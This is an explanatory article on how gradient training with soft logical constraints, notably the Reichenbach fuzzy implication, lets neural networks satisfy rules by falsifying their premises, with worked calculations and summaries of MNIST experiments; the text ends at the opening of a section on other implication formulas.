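# Degenerate satisfaction of soft logical constraints in gradient-based training

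## What a soft logical constraint is

A soft logical constraint is a rule about a neural network's outputs, written as a formula whose value ranges from 0 when the outputs break the rule to 1 when they fully satisfy it. Training adjusts the network to raise this value. The technique belongs to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic logic, and people mostly use it to teach a network something when they have few or no labelled examples of it.

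The standard small example uses handwritten digits. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the label from every "6" in the training data of MNIST, a public collection of digit images. The network still had labelled images of the other nine digits, but for the 6 it had only the rule that an image is a 6 if it is a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) reused the task under the name "MNIST 6". Each of their training examples combines a labelled image with an unlabelled 6 and a rotated copy of that 6.

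A network can learn to obey this rule in two ways. It can learn to answer "6" for the upright image, as intended. Or it can learn never to answer "9" for the turned image, so that the "if" part is never true and the rule holds automatically. Such a network obeys the rule on every image but may still be unable to recognise a 6. The labels do little to prevent this, since the labelled images are all upright.

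### Why a false premise makes a rule true

In the rule "if P then Q", P is the premise and Q is the consequent. In classical logic, this rule means "not P, or Q". Logicians call this material implication, and it is false only when P is true and Q is false.

| Premise P | Consequent Q | "If P then Q" | Example for "all ravens are black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | a black raven |
| true | false | false | a white raven |
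| false | true | true | a lump of coal |
| false | false | true | a white shoe |

"All ravens are black" means that, for every thing there is, if it is a raven, it is black. Only a raven of another colour refutes this, so the conditional is true of coal and shoes, which are not ravens. If a false premise made the conditional false, a white shoe would refute the claim about ravens, and so would everything else that is not a raven.

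The convention is disputable as an account of ordinary speech. Adams (1965), in *Logic of Conditionals*, stated it as a principle for formal analysis and immediately remarked that, put so baldly, it looks very dubious. It lets us infer from "the moon is not made of cheese" that "if the moon is made of cheese, it is edible", or the same sentence with any other ending. This matters little for general rules about classes of things, which are what networks are usually given, because the convention gives the right answer for them on every row.

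A logician checks a rule against fixed facts. During training, the network's own outputs take the place of those facts, and the trouble arises because training can change these outputs.

A rule is vacuously satisfied whenever its premise is false, and this is often correct. A white shoe satisfies "all ravens are black" in this way, and an image of a "3" satisfies the digit rule because a turned 3 is not a 9. Degenerate satisfaction is the case where training makes the network predict that the premise is false on an input where it is true. For example, a network can satisfy the raven rule by misclassifying a raven as "not a raven". The rule has the same truth value for the shoe and the misclassified raven, so telling them apart requires knowing whether the object was a raven, and that label is often missing.

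van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, put the ambiguity in terms of corrections. Suppose a network reports a raven that is not black. One could trust "raven" and correct the colour, or trust the colour and withdraw "raven". One could also distrust both outputs and conclude that the object was a black thing of some other kind, or accept the bird as an exception, since white ravens do exist. Withdrawing "raven" is the right correction if the object was a shoe and the wrong one if it was a black raven in bad light. The rule alone does not settle which of these it was.

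Degenerate satisfaction has several names. Takemura and Inoue call it a "constraint satisfaction shortcut". Li and colleagues use "shortcut satisfaction" in a slightly wider sense, for a model settling on one easy way of satisfying a constraint for all inputs, whatever the form of the constraint. The term "implication bias" comes from *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022), which uses it informally for the tendency to negate premises. The paper formally defines it as a property of the training formula, where lowering the truth value of a premise that is already close to false can still raise the truth value of the rule. This property makes degenerate satisfaction likely, so the formal definition describes a cause of degenerate satisfaction rather than the outcome itself.

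### From true and false to numbers

The truth table can't be used directly for training. A tiny change to the network either leaves the rule's truth value unchanged or flips it, which doesn't show which small changes would help. Fuzzy logic, which logicians developed for vague terms such as "tall", solves this by allowing truth values anywhere between 0 (completely false) and 1 (completely true). In a neural network, the truth value is usually the network's score for an answer. For the digit rule, the premise's truth value a is the network's score for "9" on the turned image, and the consequent's truth value c is its score for "6" on the upright image.

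The logical words then need counterparts in arithmetic. For "not", the usual choice is 1 - x. For "or", a common choice is x + y - xy, which adds the two truth values and takes away the overlap that the addition counts twice. From these the formula for a whole rule follows in three steps:

1. "Not P" has the value 1 - a.
2. "Not P, or Q" has the value (1 - a) + c - (1 - a)c.
3. The last term equals c - ac, so the two c's cancel and the result is 1 - a + ac.

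This is the Reichenbach implication. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), which presents a framework for training networks on logical formulas, obtains it from the same two ingredients, and He and colleagues describe it as widely used in systems of this type. At the four corners, where a and c are exactly 0 or 1, it has to agree with the truth table, and it does:

| a | c | 1 - a + ac |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 - 1 + 1 = 1 |
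| 1 | 0 | 1 - 1 + 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 - 0 + 0 = 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 - 0 + 0 = 1 |

For values between 0 and 1, the formula 1 - a + ac is easier to read as 1 - a(1 - c). The rule falls short of full truth by a(1 - c), the truth of the premise times the falsity of the consequent, so it is fully true when either factor is zero. Suppose a network is given an unlabelled 6 and scores the turned image 0.8 for "9" (a) and the upright image 0.1 for "6" (c). The rule then has the truth value 1 - 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.28. Raising c to 1 brings this value to 1, but so does lowering a to 0 while c stays at 0.1.

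Choosing a different fuzzy implication does not avoid this, because every function that meets the general definition equals 1 when the premise is false, whatever the consequent. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) defines a fuzzy implication as any function of a and c that is decreasing in a, increasing in c, and equal to 1 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1, 0). When a = 0, the value is already 1 at c = 0, and it cannot fall as c rises or exceed 1, so it is 1 for every c.

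The definition leaves open how an implication behaves between 0 and 1. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) gives a general recipe, which is to put 1 - a and c into a chosen version of "or". Each version yields its own implication. There are other constructions, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Fuzzy Implication Functions* (2025) lists ten basic functions besides Reichenbach's. They all agree when a and c are each 0 or 1, but they can affect training very differently.

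The formula is named after Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science who argued that two truth values are not enough for statements about the empirical world, as *Hans Reichenbach's Probability Logic* recounts. His own "probability implication" is a different notion, a link between two classes that holds to some degree p, but it also has a vacuous case. In *Note on Probability Implication*, Reichenbach (1941) held that p has a single value when the premise class has members and can be any number from 0 to 1 when the class is empty. He attributed this to the connection with material implication.

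### The loss that training lowers

Training adjusts the numbers in a network, called parameters, to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. The gradient of the loss contains one slope for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training repeatedly moves every parameter a small step against its slope, so that the loss goes down.

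To bring a rule into this process, one turns its truth value into a penalty, the logic loss. He and colleagues require only that the penalty fall as the truth value rises and reach zero when the rule is completely true. The simplest choice is one minus the truth value, which for the Reichenbach implication is a(1 - c). The logic loss then joins the task loss, the ordinary penalty for wrong answers on labelled examples:

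total loss = task loss + λ × logic loss

The experimenter chooses the weight λ by trial. The constraint is soft in two ways. Its truth values lie between 0 and 1, and the network can violate it and incur a penalty scaled by λ. In one set of experiments, van Krieken and colleagues used a weight of 10 for the combination of formulas that included the Reichenbach implication and 1 for the others. Li and colleagues regard this dependence on the weight as a weakness of the whole approach, particularly when the two losses conflict.

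In the digit task, no labelled image is a 6, so the task loss never trains the network to answer "6". Only the logic loss can do that, but it can fall just as far if the score for "9" on the turned image drops instead.

The method is attractive because unlabelled data are easy to get and people can often state a known regularity in one line. Van Krieken and colleagues illustrate it with an unlabelled picture of a chair and the rule that the parts of a chair are cushions or armrests. The network gives a score of 0.9 to the first object being a chair and 0.95 to the second object being part of it. It scores the second object 0.5 for "cushion" and 0.1 for "armrest". With multiplication for "and", the premise has the truth value 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The consequent has 0.5 + 0.1 - 0.05 = 0.55, and the whole rule has about 0.62. The shortfall from 1 provides a training signal without labels. A sensible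 correction would be to raise the score for "cushion", the likelier of the two parts, but lowering the score for "chair" would also raise the rule's truth value.

Other rules in this literature are similar. Li and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten arithmetic with labels for as little as 2% of the training data, and added the rule that two operators never appear side by side. In another task, the network predicted the shortest distance between points in a graph, and the rules were that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A and that a detour through a third point is never shorter. For photographs, the rule was that the network's probability for a group of classes, such as "people" (girl, boy, baby, man and woman), should be either 0 or 100%. None of these rules is stated in the form "if P then Q", which is one reason Li and colleagues define shortcut satisfaction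 more broadly than as satisfaction by a false premise.

Researchers also study whether a low logic loss corresponds to a satisfied rule. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls this correspondence "adequacy" and argues that no existing real-valued logic provides it along with the other desirable properties. Degenerate satisfaction is a separate problem that better adequacy would not solve. In the digit task, a network that never answers "9" for a turned image completely satisfies the rule, in both the classical and fuzzy senses, without achieving what the rule was written to achieve.

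He and colleagues name two things that can close that gap: enough labelled examples to teach the network when the premise is true, or a set of rules complete enough to reveal when training has wrongly made a premise false. Either would work for the digits. For example, a few labelled images of turned 6s would show the network that the premise holds for them. But people use logical rules mainly when labels are scarce, and a complete set of rules is rarely available, so the method tends to be used where the protection against degenerate satisfaction is weakest.

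## How gradient ascent moves one rule's premise and consequent

Whether training repairs a broken rule by lowering a or raising c depends on the logic loss's gradient with respect to each. For the Reichenbach implication, one can work this out by hand for a single rule on a single example. The calculation ignores the task loss and all other examples, which also affect the network's weights in real training.

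The rule's truth value is 1 - a(1 - c), where a is the truth value of the premise and c is that of the consequent. If c stays fixed, a small increase in a lowers the rule's truth value by 1 - c times that increase. If a stays fixed, a small increase in c raises it by a times that increase. So gradient ascent pushes a down with strength 1 - c (the premise gradient) and pushes c up with strength a (the consequent gradient).

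Van Krieken and colleagues give both slopes and connect them to two classical rules of inference. Modus ponens is the inference from a true premise to a true consequent, and gradient ascent correspondingly raises c when a is high. Lowering a when c is low corresponds to modus tollens, the inference from a false consequent to a false premise.

Neither push depends on the value it acts on, so the premise gradient does not weaken as the premise becomes false. When c is 0, it has its full strength of 1 whether a is 0.9 or 0.001. Van Krieken and colleagues computed how strongly the chair rule pushes on every score in their picture of a chair. The largest push on any part of a premise, about 0.50, fell on the statement that the first object is part of itself, which the network already scored at 0.001. The push was in the right direction, but the score could hardly fall any further. The scores that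 could have made the matching consequent true received a push of about 0.003 each.

### The dividing line

The constants, boundaries and times below are calculated from these two slopes, not taken from the literature. The calculations use the simplest assumption, that training moves a and c directly, each at a speed equal to its gradient.

It helps to write b for 1 - c, the falsity of the consequent. The logic loss is then just ab, which is zero once either factor is. The two slopes become:

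- a falls at speed b;
- b falls at speed a.

By the chain rule, a² falls at the rate 2ab, and so does b². Their difference therefore never changes:

a² - (1 - c)² = constant

The starting point therefore determines the outcome. If a is larger than 1 - c at the start, it stays larger, so 1 - c reaches zero first and the rule ends up true because its consequent is true. If a is smaller, a reaches zero first and the premise ends up false. The boundary between the two outcomes is a + c = 1.

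| Start (a, c) | a + c | a² - (1 - c)² | End (a, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.11 | (0.33, 1) |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 1.1 | 0.17 | (0.41, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.9 | -0.17 | (0, 0.59) |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | -0.80 | (0, 0.106) |

The end values are square roots of the constants. In the first row, for example, a ends at the square root of 0.11, or about 0.33. Van Krieken and colleagues use the same starting values in their example of a network that scores an object 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black", and say that training could end at about 0.3 and 1.

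The third row is the earlier digit example. Its premise is true and the network gives it a fairly high score, but the rule still drives the score for "9" to zero. The second row's starting scores each differ from the third row's by only 0.1, yet it ends on the opposite side.

A point that starts exactly on the line stays on it. Both a and 1 - c shrink together towards zero without reaching it, so the premise approaches false as the consequent approaches true. A network that classifies an object as a white raven with full certainty is at (1, 0), which is on the line, and the rule moves it towards "a black thing that is not a raven". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* also notes that the two slopes are equal on this line. It interprets this as distrusting both observations and regards that correction as somewhat useless.

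In the first two rows the rule works as intended and the consequent becomes fully true, but the premise still loses about half of its truth value because the premise gradient is above zero for as long as c is below 1. The fraction that survives is the square root of 1 - ((1 - c)/a)², where a and c are the starting values. For the raven this is 55%. If the object was a black raven in bad light, the network has learned the right colour but has also become less sure that the bird is a raven, although nothing in the picture supports that second change.

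How often training starts above the line depends on the task. If starting points were spread evenly over all values of a and c, half would fall above it, but in practice they are not. An untrained ten-way classifier gives each digit a score of about 0.1, which is the last row of the table. In the digit task, the labels include no 6, so the task loss then only lowers the network's score for "6", the consequent. When c is close to 0, the premise has to start close to 1 to be above the line.

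### The same path with sigmoids

In a real network, training moves a and c indirectly. The network computes a number x of any size, and a function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(-x)), maps it into the range from 0 to 1. With the sigmoid, x is the log-odds of the score, so for a score of a it is the natural logarithm of a/(1 - a). Log-odds of 0 mean a score of one half, and large negative log-odds mean a score near 0.

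Training moves the log-odds, and a small change in the log-odds changes the score a by a(1 - a) times as much. This factor is at most one quarter and is tiny when the score is close to 0 or 1, so the sigmoid slows changes in all scores, especially extreme ones.

Let u be the log-odds of a, and v the log-odds of b = 1 - c. The path follows in four steps:

1. The push on u is the push on a times the sigmoid's factor, so u falls at speed b × a(1 - a).
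2. In the same way, v falls at speed a × b(1 - b).
3. Both speeds contain ab. Cancelling it leaves the ratio (1 - a) to (1 - b), so a small change du divided by 1 - a always equals the accompanying change dv divided by 1 - b.
4. Since 1/(1 - a) = 1 + e^u, and likewise for b and v, this means (1 + e^u)du = (1 + e^v)dv. Adding up the small changes gives the constant.

u + e^u - v - e^v = constant

The expression x + e^x increases with x, so whichever of u and v starts larger stays larger. The two are equal exactly when a = 1 - c, so the dividing line is still a + c = 1.

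Sigmoid scores change the end of the path. They never quite reach 0 or 1, so on every path a keeps falling towards 0 and c keeps rising towards 1 for as long as training continues. The line determines which gets close to its limit first. From (0.6, 0.5), a is down to 0.19 when c reaches 0.9, and to 0.024 when c reaches 0.99. From (0.9, 0.2), a is still 0.73 and then 0.53 at those points, because the sigmoid is flat near 0.9 and a falls little at first. In practice training stops long before the limit, but a rule that keeps acting after its consequent is nearly true also keeps lowering its premise.

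Below the line the difference in speed is extreme. Take one unit of time as the time in which a steady push of strength 1 moves a log-odds by 1. The start (0.1, 0.1) has u = -2.197 and v = 2.197, so the constant is -13.28. From there:

- a falls tenfold, to 0.01, after about 108 units of time, while c has only moved from 0.10 to 0.13;
- c reaches one half after about 368,000 units, when a is about 4.6 in a million.

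The delay occurs because the gradient on the consequent equals a. Training first drives a down, which shrinks the gradient that would have raised c. Takemura and Inoue describe a network that suppresses "9" on turned images as never receiving a gradient signal about what a 6 looks like. For the Reichenbach implication, the signal never reaches zero, but learning from it would take thousands of times longer than anyone trains.

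The same point holds for a start closer to the digit task, in which the network has the premise right. Suppose it scores the turned 6 at 0.95 for "9" (a) and the upright image at 0.01 for "6" (c). If training moved a and c directly, c would rise to 0.72 by the time a reached 0, so the network would at least have learned something about the 6. With sigmoids, a falls to 0.1 within about 40 units of time while c rises only to 0.013, because the sigmoid is nearly flat where its output is 0.01.

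Li and colleagues saw this pattern in actual training, where the earlier methods they tested satisfied the digit rule only by making its premise false. One of those methods, DL2, gives each statement a loss that is zero when the statement holds, instead of using fuzzy logic. For "or", it multiplies the losses of the alternatives, so "not P, or Q" has a loss such as a(1 - c). The smaller of the two losses likewise shrinks faster, provided that both are equally easy to change.

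The calculation above makes two simplifications that matter. It uses separate sigmoids, but many classifiers use a softmax, which makes the scores for all classes add up to 1. Lowering the score for "9" then raises the score for some other digit, which would change the times above. The calculation also treats a and c as if separate parameters controlled them, although both scores in the digit rule come from one network.

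### When one side is easier to learn

So far the premise and the consequent have responded equally to a push of equal strength. Suppose instead that the premise moves k times as readily. With a and c moving directly again, a falls at speed kb and b still falls at speed a. The quantity that stays constant is now a² - k(1 - c)², and the boundary becomes:

a = √k × (1 - c)

With k = 4, a completely true premise needs a consequent above one half for the rule to act as intended. The raven at (0.6, 0.5), which was above the old line, is now below the boundary and ends at (0, 0.6). Only a quarter of evenly spread starting points would lead to the intended side. Making the consequent move more readily shifts the boundary just as gradually. The consequent would have to move more than 81 times as readily as the premise to put the start (0.1, 0.1) above the boundary.

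The value of k depends on the network, the data and what the network has already learned; the rule's formula does not fix it. Li and colleagues describe the way a model settles on to satisfy a rule as "easy", and k is one measure of that ease. To make the consequent true, the network has to learn the shape of an unlabelled digit, whereas it can make the premise false by no longer giving an answer it has already learned. This suggests a k above 1, although the labelled 9s, which look much like turned 6s, push k lower through the task loss.

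The sigmoid also acts like a k that changes along the path, equal at each point to the square of a(1 - a)/(c(1 - c)). At (0.95, 0.01) k is about 23, which is why the consequent hardly moved there. On the line a + c = 1, a(1 - a) equals c(1 - c), so k is 1 and the line stays where it was.

If the premise is also easier to learn, the square-root boundary no longer applies, and the long-run effect is worse. In the limit, the premise a shrinks in proportion to (1 - c)^k. With k = 2, the raven at (0.6, 0.5) has a premise of 0.014 when its consequent reaches 0.9, compared with 0.19 when k = 1.

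Shared parameters add one more effect. A change to the network that raises c may also raise or lower a. Let m measure this overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for scores that always move together, and let the two scores otherwise be equally easy to move. Then a changes at the rate m × a - (1 - c), and c changes at the rate a - m × (1 - c). The dividing line is again a + c = 1, for every m below 1, but two things that were certain before no longer are:

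- Well above the line, the premise can rise along with the consequent. At (0.9, 0.5) with m = 0.8, a rises at the rate 0.22.
- Well below it, the consequent can fall along with the premise. At (0.1, 0.1) with m = 0.5, c falls at the rate 0.35, so a rule meant to teach the 6 makes the network worse at recognising it.

### Premises with several conditions

Many rules, like the one about chairs, have more than one condition in the "if" part. "And" multiplies the truth values of the conditions, so long premises start out with lower truth values. If the network scores each of five conditions at 0.8, the premise has a truth value of only 0.33. The consequent gradient equals the premise's truth value, so it is also smaller.

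One false condition is also enough to make the premise false. As van Krieken and colleagues point out, a rule with several conditions in its premise does not determine which one training should lower. Under the product formula, the push on each condition is (1 - c) times the product of the other conditions, so the least true condition receives the strongest push.

The earlier calculation extends to a rule with several conditions, where the logic loss is the product of all the conditions and 1 - c. If training moves each factor directly, the difference between the squares of any two factors stays constant, and the factor that starts smallest reaches zero first. So the consequent becomes true only if 1 - c starts smaller than every condition. With sigmoids, the order of the factors also stays the same throughout.

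In the chair picture, this leads to the sensible correction. "Or" in the consequent adds a factor for each alternative, so there are four: 0.9 for "chair", 0.95 for "part of", 0.5 for "not a cushion" and 0.9 for "not an armrest". The smallest, "not a cushion", falls to zero, so the network ends up certain that the part is a cushion. Meanwhile, the score for "chair" drops from 0.9 to 0.75, and the score for "armrest" rises from 0.1 to 0.25.

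A premise with more conditions is easier to make false. Suppose a rule has five conditions at 0.9 each and a consequent at 0.3. Here 1 - c is 0.7, the smallest factor, so the consequent rises to 1. But each condition falls to 0.57, which lowers their product from 0.59 to 0.06 and makes the premise almost entirely false. If one of the five conditions starts at 0.6 instead, that condition falls to zero and the consequent stops at 0.64.

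Every added condition is another factor that might be smaller than 1 - c. If all the starting values were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the consequent would become true in half of the cases with one condition, a third with two and a sixth with five. Takemura and Inoue note that the product's gradients vanish when any condition is close to zero. So once one condition in a premise nears zero, the push on the consequent and the other conditions fades, while that condition is still pushed down.

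## What happens when a rule is applied to a whole training set

On a single example, the starting scores determine whether training makes the consequent true or the premise false. But a rule such as "all ravens are black" applies to every object in the training data, and training sums its gradients over all of them. Most of those objects are not ravens, so they already satisfy the rule. They still supply most of the gradient, and nearly all of it lowers the score for "raven".

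### Most examples lie near (0, 0)

With an untrained ten-way classifier, a rule with one condition in its premise starts near a = 0.1 and c = 0.1 on every example. With two conditions, a starts at about 0.01. As the network learns from its labels, most examples move even closer to (0, 0), because most things are neither ravens nor black.

At (0, 0) the premise gradient, 1 - c, is 1, and the consequent gradient, a, is 0. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that if most predictions lie near this corner, most of the gradient goes into lowering premises. This is called the corner effect. They had first described the imbalance a year earlier in *Semi-Supervised Learning using Differentiable Reasoning* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2019), where they computed it for the picture of a chair and its cushion. The two objects make four ordered pairs, only one of which is a chair and its part.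 The average premise gradient was 0.458 and the average consequent gradient was 0.214.

The imbalance grows with more objects. In an invented batch of 100 objects, the network scores the only black raven 0.9 for "raven" and 0.2 for "black", and scores the other 99 objects 0.05 for each. The raven has a premise gradient of 0.8 and a consequent gradient of 0.9, so if the network trained on it alone, it would end up classifying it as a black raven. The other 99 objects add about 94 to the premise total and 5 to the consequent total, so only about 6% of the total gradient goes to consequents.

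### How the push reaches the raven

If each object had its own a and c, the 99 other objects would not affect the raven's scores. But a network computes all the scores from the same parameters. Each parameter's update adds up the loss gradients for every score in the batch, each weighted by how much that score depends on the parameter.

The simplest case is a parameter that raises the "raven" score of every object equally. If the scores come from sigmoids, each object's downward push on this parameter is (1 - c) × a(1 - a). The raven contributes 0.07 and the other objects together contribute 4.5, about sixty times as much. The corresponding parameter for "black" gets a total upward push of only 0.4. So training lowers the "raven" score of every object, including the one raven.

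Real networks also have parameters that respond to particular features. Updating these for one object has less effect on the outputs for other objects, and the size of the effect depends on how similar the objects are. A grey pigeon in a tree shares more features with a raven than a white shoe does, so lowering the "raven" output for the pigeon also lowers it for the raven more than lowering it for the shoe would.

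The sigmoid weakens the corner effect as the network's scores move closer to 0 or 1. If the 99 objects had scores of 0.001 instead of 0.05, their combined push on the shared parameter would be about 0.1, close to the raven's 0.07. The effect is therefore strongest early in training and in networks whose scores stay further from 0 and 1.

Labelling the premise for a few ravens can stop its score from collapsing, provided those ravens look enough like the unlabelled ones. With the usual cross-entropy task loss, a labelled raven with score a pushes its own log-odds up with strength 1 - a. At a score of 0.05 this is 0.95, as much as the downward push from 21 of the irrelevant objects if both losses have the same weight. At 0.01 it balances about a hundred of them.

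Other rules can also help, since a rule with "raven" in its consequent raises the raven score on some examples. A softmax also prevents the network from rejecting every class at once, though the network can still favour a wrong one.

If the premise has no labels and appears in no other rule, nothing in the loss keeps the network from making it false for every input. A network that always answers "not a raven" then has a logic loss of exactly zero. The rotated 6 is close to such a case.

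### What the aggregator changes

The aggregator is the function that combines the rule's truth values over many examples into one number. A plain average weights all examples equally, so it does not change the corner effect. Van Krieken and colleagues examined two alternatives that give more weight to examples on which the rule fails. In both formulas below, x is the rule's truth value on one example.

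The first aggregator is the sum of the logarithms of the truth values. Maximising it is the same as maximising their product, and it resembles the cross-entropy loss. The slope of log x is 1/x, so this aggregator divides both gradients by the rule's truth value, x. An example with x = 0.1 gets ten times the weight of one with x = 1. But at (0, 0) the rule is fully true, so x = 1 and the premise gradient is still 1.

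The second is based on the root-mean-square error:

1 - √(average of (1 - x)²)

Its slope is proportional to 1 - x, the amount by which the rule falls short on that example. At (0, 0) this shortfall is zero, and the premise gradient is zero too.

The table shows the percentage of the gradient that goes to consequents under each of the three aggregators on the invented batch. The 99 irrelevant objects have scores of 0.05 in one case and 0.01 in the other.

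| Aggregator | Irrelevant scores 0.05 | Irrelevant scores 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6% | 2% |
| Sum of logarithms | 8% | 4% |
| Root-mean-square error | 15% | 30% |

With the first two, the imbalance gets worse as the network learns to reject the irrelevant objects, but with the root-mean-square error it gets better because those objects drop out of the sum.

Any aggregator of this kind multiplies the premise gradient and the consequent gradient of an example by the same number, so their ratio remains 1 - c to a and the direction of the push on that example does not change. The premise score of an example with a + c < 1 would still fall toward 0 if training moved the example's scores independently. Both alternatives speed up this fall on the examples that violate the rule most, because they give those examples the largest weights.

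Some aggregators are unusable for other reasons. The minimum passes a gradient only to the example with the lowest truth value, which may be a real exception to the rule, and van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a raven covered in red paint. The Łukasiewicz aggregator, from a standard system of fuzzy logic, has no gradient unless the truth values are almost all close to 1. If the truth values of n examples are uniformly distributed, the chance of a nonzero gradient is 1 in n!, which is less than one in three million for ten examples.

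### The raven paradox and class imbalance

The ravens in this literature come from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who discussed what counts as evidence for a general statement in 1945. His paradox, as van Krieken and colleagues present it, starts from two plausible premises:

1. Observing an instance of a statement is evidence for it.
2. Evidence for a statement is also evidence for every logically equivalent statement.

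"All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe is an instance of the second statement, so it is evidence that ravens are black, although it seems odd that we could learn about ravens by looking at shoes.

Training on a rule has a similar symmetry. If a network trained on the rule "all ravens are black" reports a white raven, changing the report to either "a black raven" or "a white thing that is not a raven" raises the rule's truth value from 0 to 1. The totals over a training set are symmetrical too. If one network has identified a thousand black ravens and one white raven, and another has identified a thousand white shoes and one white raven, the rule is equally true for both, although only the first network has identified many ravens that obey it.

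The parallel is limited because Hempel asked how far observations support a claim, whereas here people assume that the rule is true and use it to correct the observations. Van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge that they are dealing with truth, not confirmation. The white shoe's weight also differs. A common Bayesian reply to Hempel accepts the shoe as evidence, but only very weak evidence, because things that are not black vastly outnumber ravens. The Reichenbach formula does not reduce the shoe's weight in this way. A white shoe at (0, 0) has a premise gradient of 1, as large as the consequent gradient on an object that the network is certain is a raven.

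Van Krieken and colleagues also compare the effect to class imbalance, where a classifier that sees far more examples of one class than another tends to favour the common one. Someone training on labelled data can correct this by discarding some of the common examples, but the logic loss is mostly applied to unlabelled data, where nobody knows which examples to discard.

The comparison is incomplete because in ordinary class imbalance every label is correct and only the proportions cause trouble. Here, lowering the predicted probability of "raven" for a real raven is an error however many ravens the data contain.

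### The "same digit" experiment

In 2020 van Krieken and colleagues measured where the gradient goes in practice. They used MNIST and kept the labels for only 1% of the images. One part of the network recognised single digits with a softmax. Another took the network's internal description of two images and gave a sigmoid score for whether they showed the same digit. The logic loss applied 21 rules to pairs of unlabelled images:

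- ten rules of the form "if x is a zero and y is a zero, then x and y are the same digit";
- ten of the form "if x is a zero and x and y are the same digit, then y is a zero";
- one rule saying that if x is the same digit as y, then y is the same digit as x.

The task loss covered both single digits and pairs, so every concept in the rules had some labels. Only one random pair in ten shows the same digit, so the researchers used fewer of the labelled pairs with different digits. For the rules, they combined the Reichenbach implication, the sum of logarithms, and multiplication for "and".

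The researchers defined three measures. The consequent share is the sum of all consequent gradients divided by the sum of all consequent and premise gradients. The correct-update ratio for premises is the fraction of the total premise gradient that falls on pairs whose premise really is false. The ratio for consequents is the fraction of the total consequent gradient that falls on pairs whose consequent really is true. The researchers could calculate both ratios because they had the labels withheld from training.

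| Measure | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on digits | 96.5% | 95.18% without rules |
| Consequent share | 8% | under 2% for a network that makes no mistakes |
| Correct-update ratio, premises | 99% | about 99% for random guessing |
| Correct-update ratio, consequents | 72% | about 10% for random guessing |

A second set of runs, in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, used a different formula for "and" and had similar results. Accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 95.0% without rules, and the 8% and 99% figures were the same as before.

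The consequent share of 8% is a poor sign of degenerate satisfaction, because a low share mainly shows that true premises are rare. In a network that gets every image and every pair right, the first rule has a consequent gradient only when both images are zeros, which happens in about one in a hundred random pairs. In about ninety of the hundred, the images show different digits, so the consequent is false and the premise gradient is 1. Over all 21 rules, this network's consequent share is less than 2%.

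The 99% for premises is equally uninformative. For 20 of the 21 rules, the premise is false in about 99% of pairs, so pushing equally against every premise would also score about 99%, despite being wrong on every pair whose premise is true. Van Krieken and colleagues say that only a value above 99% would clearly beat chance. The ratio therefore doesn't distinguish a network that applies the rules sensibly from one that is learning to reject all premises. The accuracy is better evidence. The rules removed more than a quarter of the errors on digits, which would be hard to explain if the network had been losing its ability to recognise them.

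Replacing the sum of logarithms with the root-mean-square error showed that much of the 99% came from the corner. This comparison used another optimiser and a smaller weight for the rules. With the root-mean-square error, the consequent share was 44%, compared with 8% for the sum of logarithms, but only 69% of the premise gradient was correct, compared with 98%. The root-mean-square error removes the pushes on pairs that the network already rejects with confidence, and those pushes are nearly always correct. Van Krieken and colleagues describe the remaining pushes as riskier but more informative, since lowering a premise that is already close to zero teaches the network little. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 96.7% against 97.0%, so a more balanced gradient did not by itself improve the network.

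### When pushing down the premise helps

If a premise is usually false, lowering its truth value is usually correct and can help the network learn. Van Krieken and colleagues tested this by training with one group of rules at a time, using a smoothed version of the Reichenbach formula. Rules of the form "if x is a zero and y is a zero, then they are the same digit" mention the digits only in the premise, so they can never directly train the network to classify an image as a zero. About 95% of their gradient went to premises, yet they raised accuracy to 95.6%, compared with 95.2% for the rules that have a digit in the consequent. The researchers explain this by noting that the first group supplies counterexamples, since two images that look different cannot both be zeros. Such rules may also have improved digit recognition indirectly, by training the layers that both parts of the network share.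 The gap of 0.4 points is small, given that accuracy without rules already varied by about 0.2 points.

The 2019 experiment by van Krieken and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained a network to name eleven types of object in photographs and to recognise which object is part of which. They used 7 labelled pictures and 2,128 unlabelled ones, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data. Premise gradients were on average about 100 times as large as consequent gradients and were nearly always correct. Precision on the object types was 0.440 without rules and 0.455 with them. A version that kept only the premise gradient reached 0.454, so this gradient can account for nearly all of the gain. A version that kept only the consequent gradient scored 0.435, which is worse than using no rules.

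The premise push was useful there, but it was too dominant. Precision rose to 0.517 when the researchers rescaled the two pushes to give consequents a quarter of the weight. They later concluded that research should embrace the premise push while balancing it against the consequent push.

These results come from data in which true premises are rare. In the MNIST 6 task, every example the rule covers contains a rotated 6, so the premise should always be true and any update that pushes it toward false is wrong. The formula is no worse in this task than in the "same digit" study. The difference is in how often the premise is true, which is only about one pair in a hundred for most of the "same digit" rules.

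When true premises are rare, the damage affects the few inputs that the rule is about, and an overall score can hide it. If one photograph in a hundred shows a raven, a network that never answers "raven" is still right about whether a photograph shows one 99% of the time. The digit experiments would have revealed such a failure, because each digit makes up about a tenth of the images and a network that stopped recognising one would lose about ten points of accuracy.

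## Other formulas for "if P then Q" and what each does to the premise

Like the Reichenbach formula, the other formulas for "if P then Q" equal 1 when the premise is false, so none of them rules out degenerate satisfaction. They differ in how strongly training pushes the premise down and the consequent up, and on which examples it does so.

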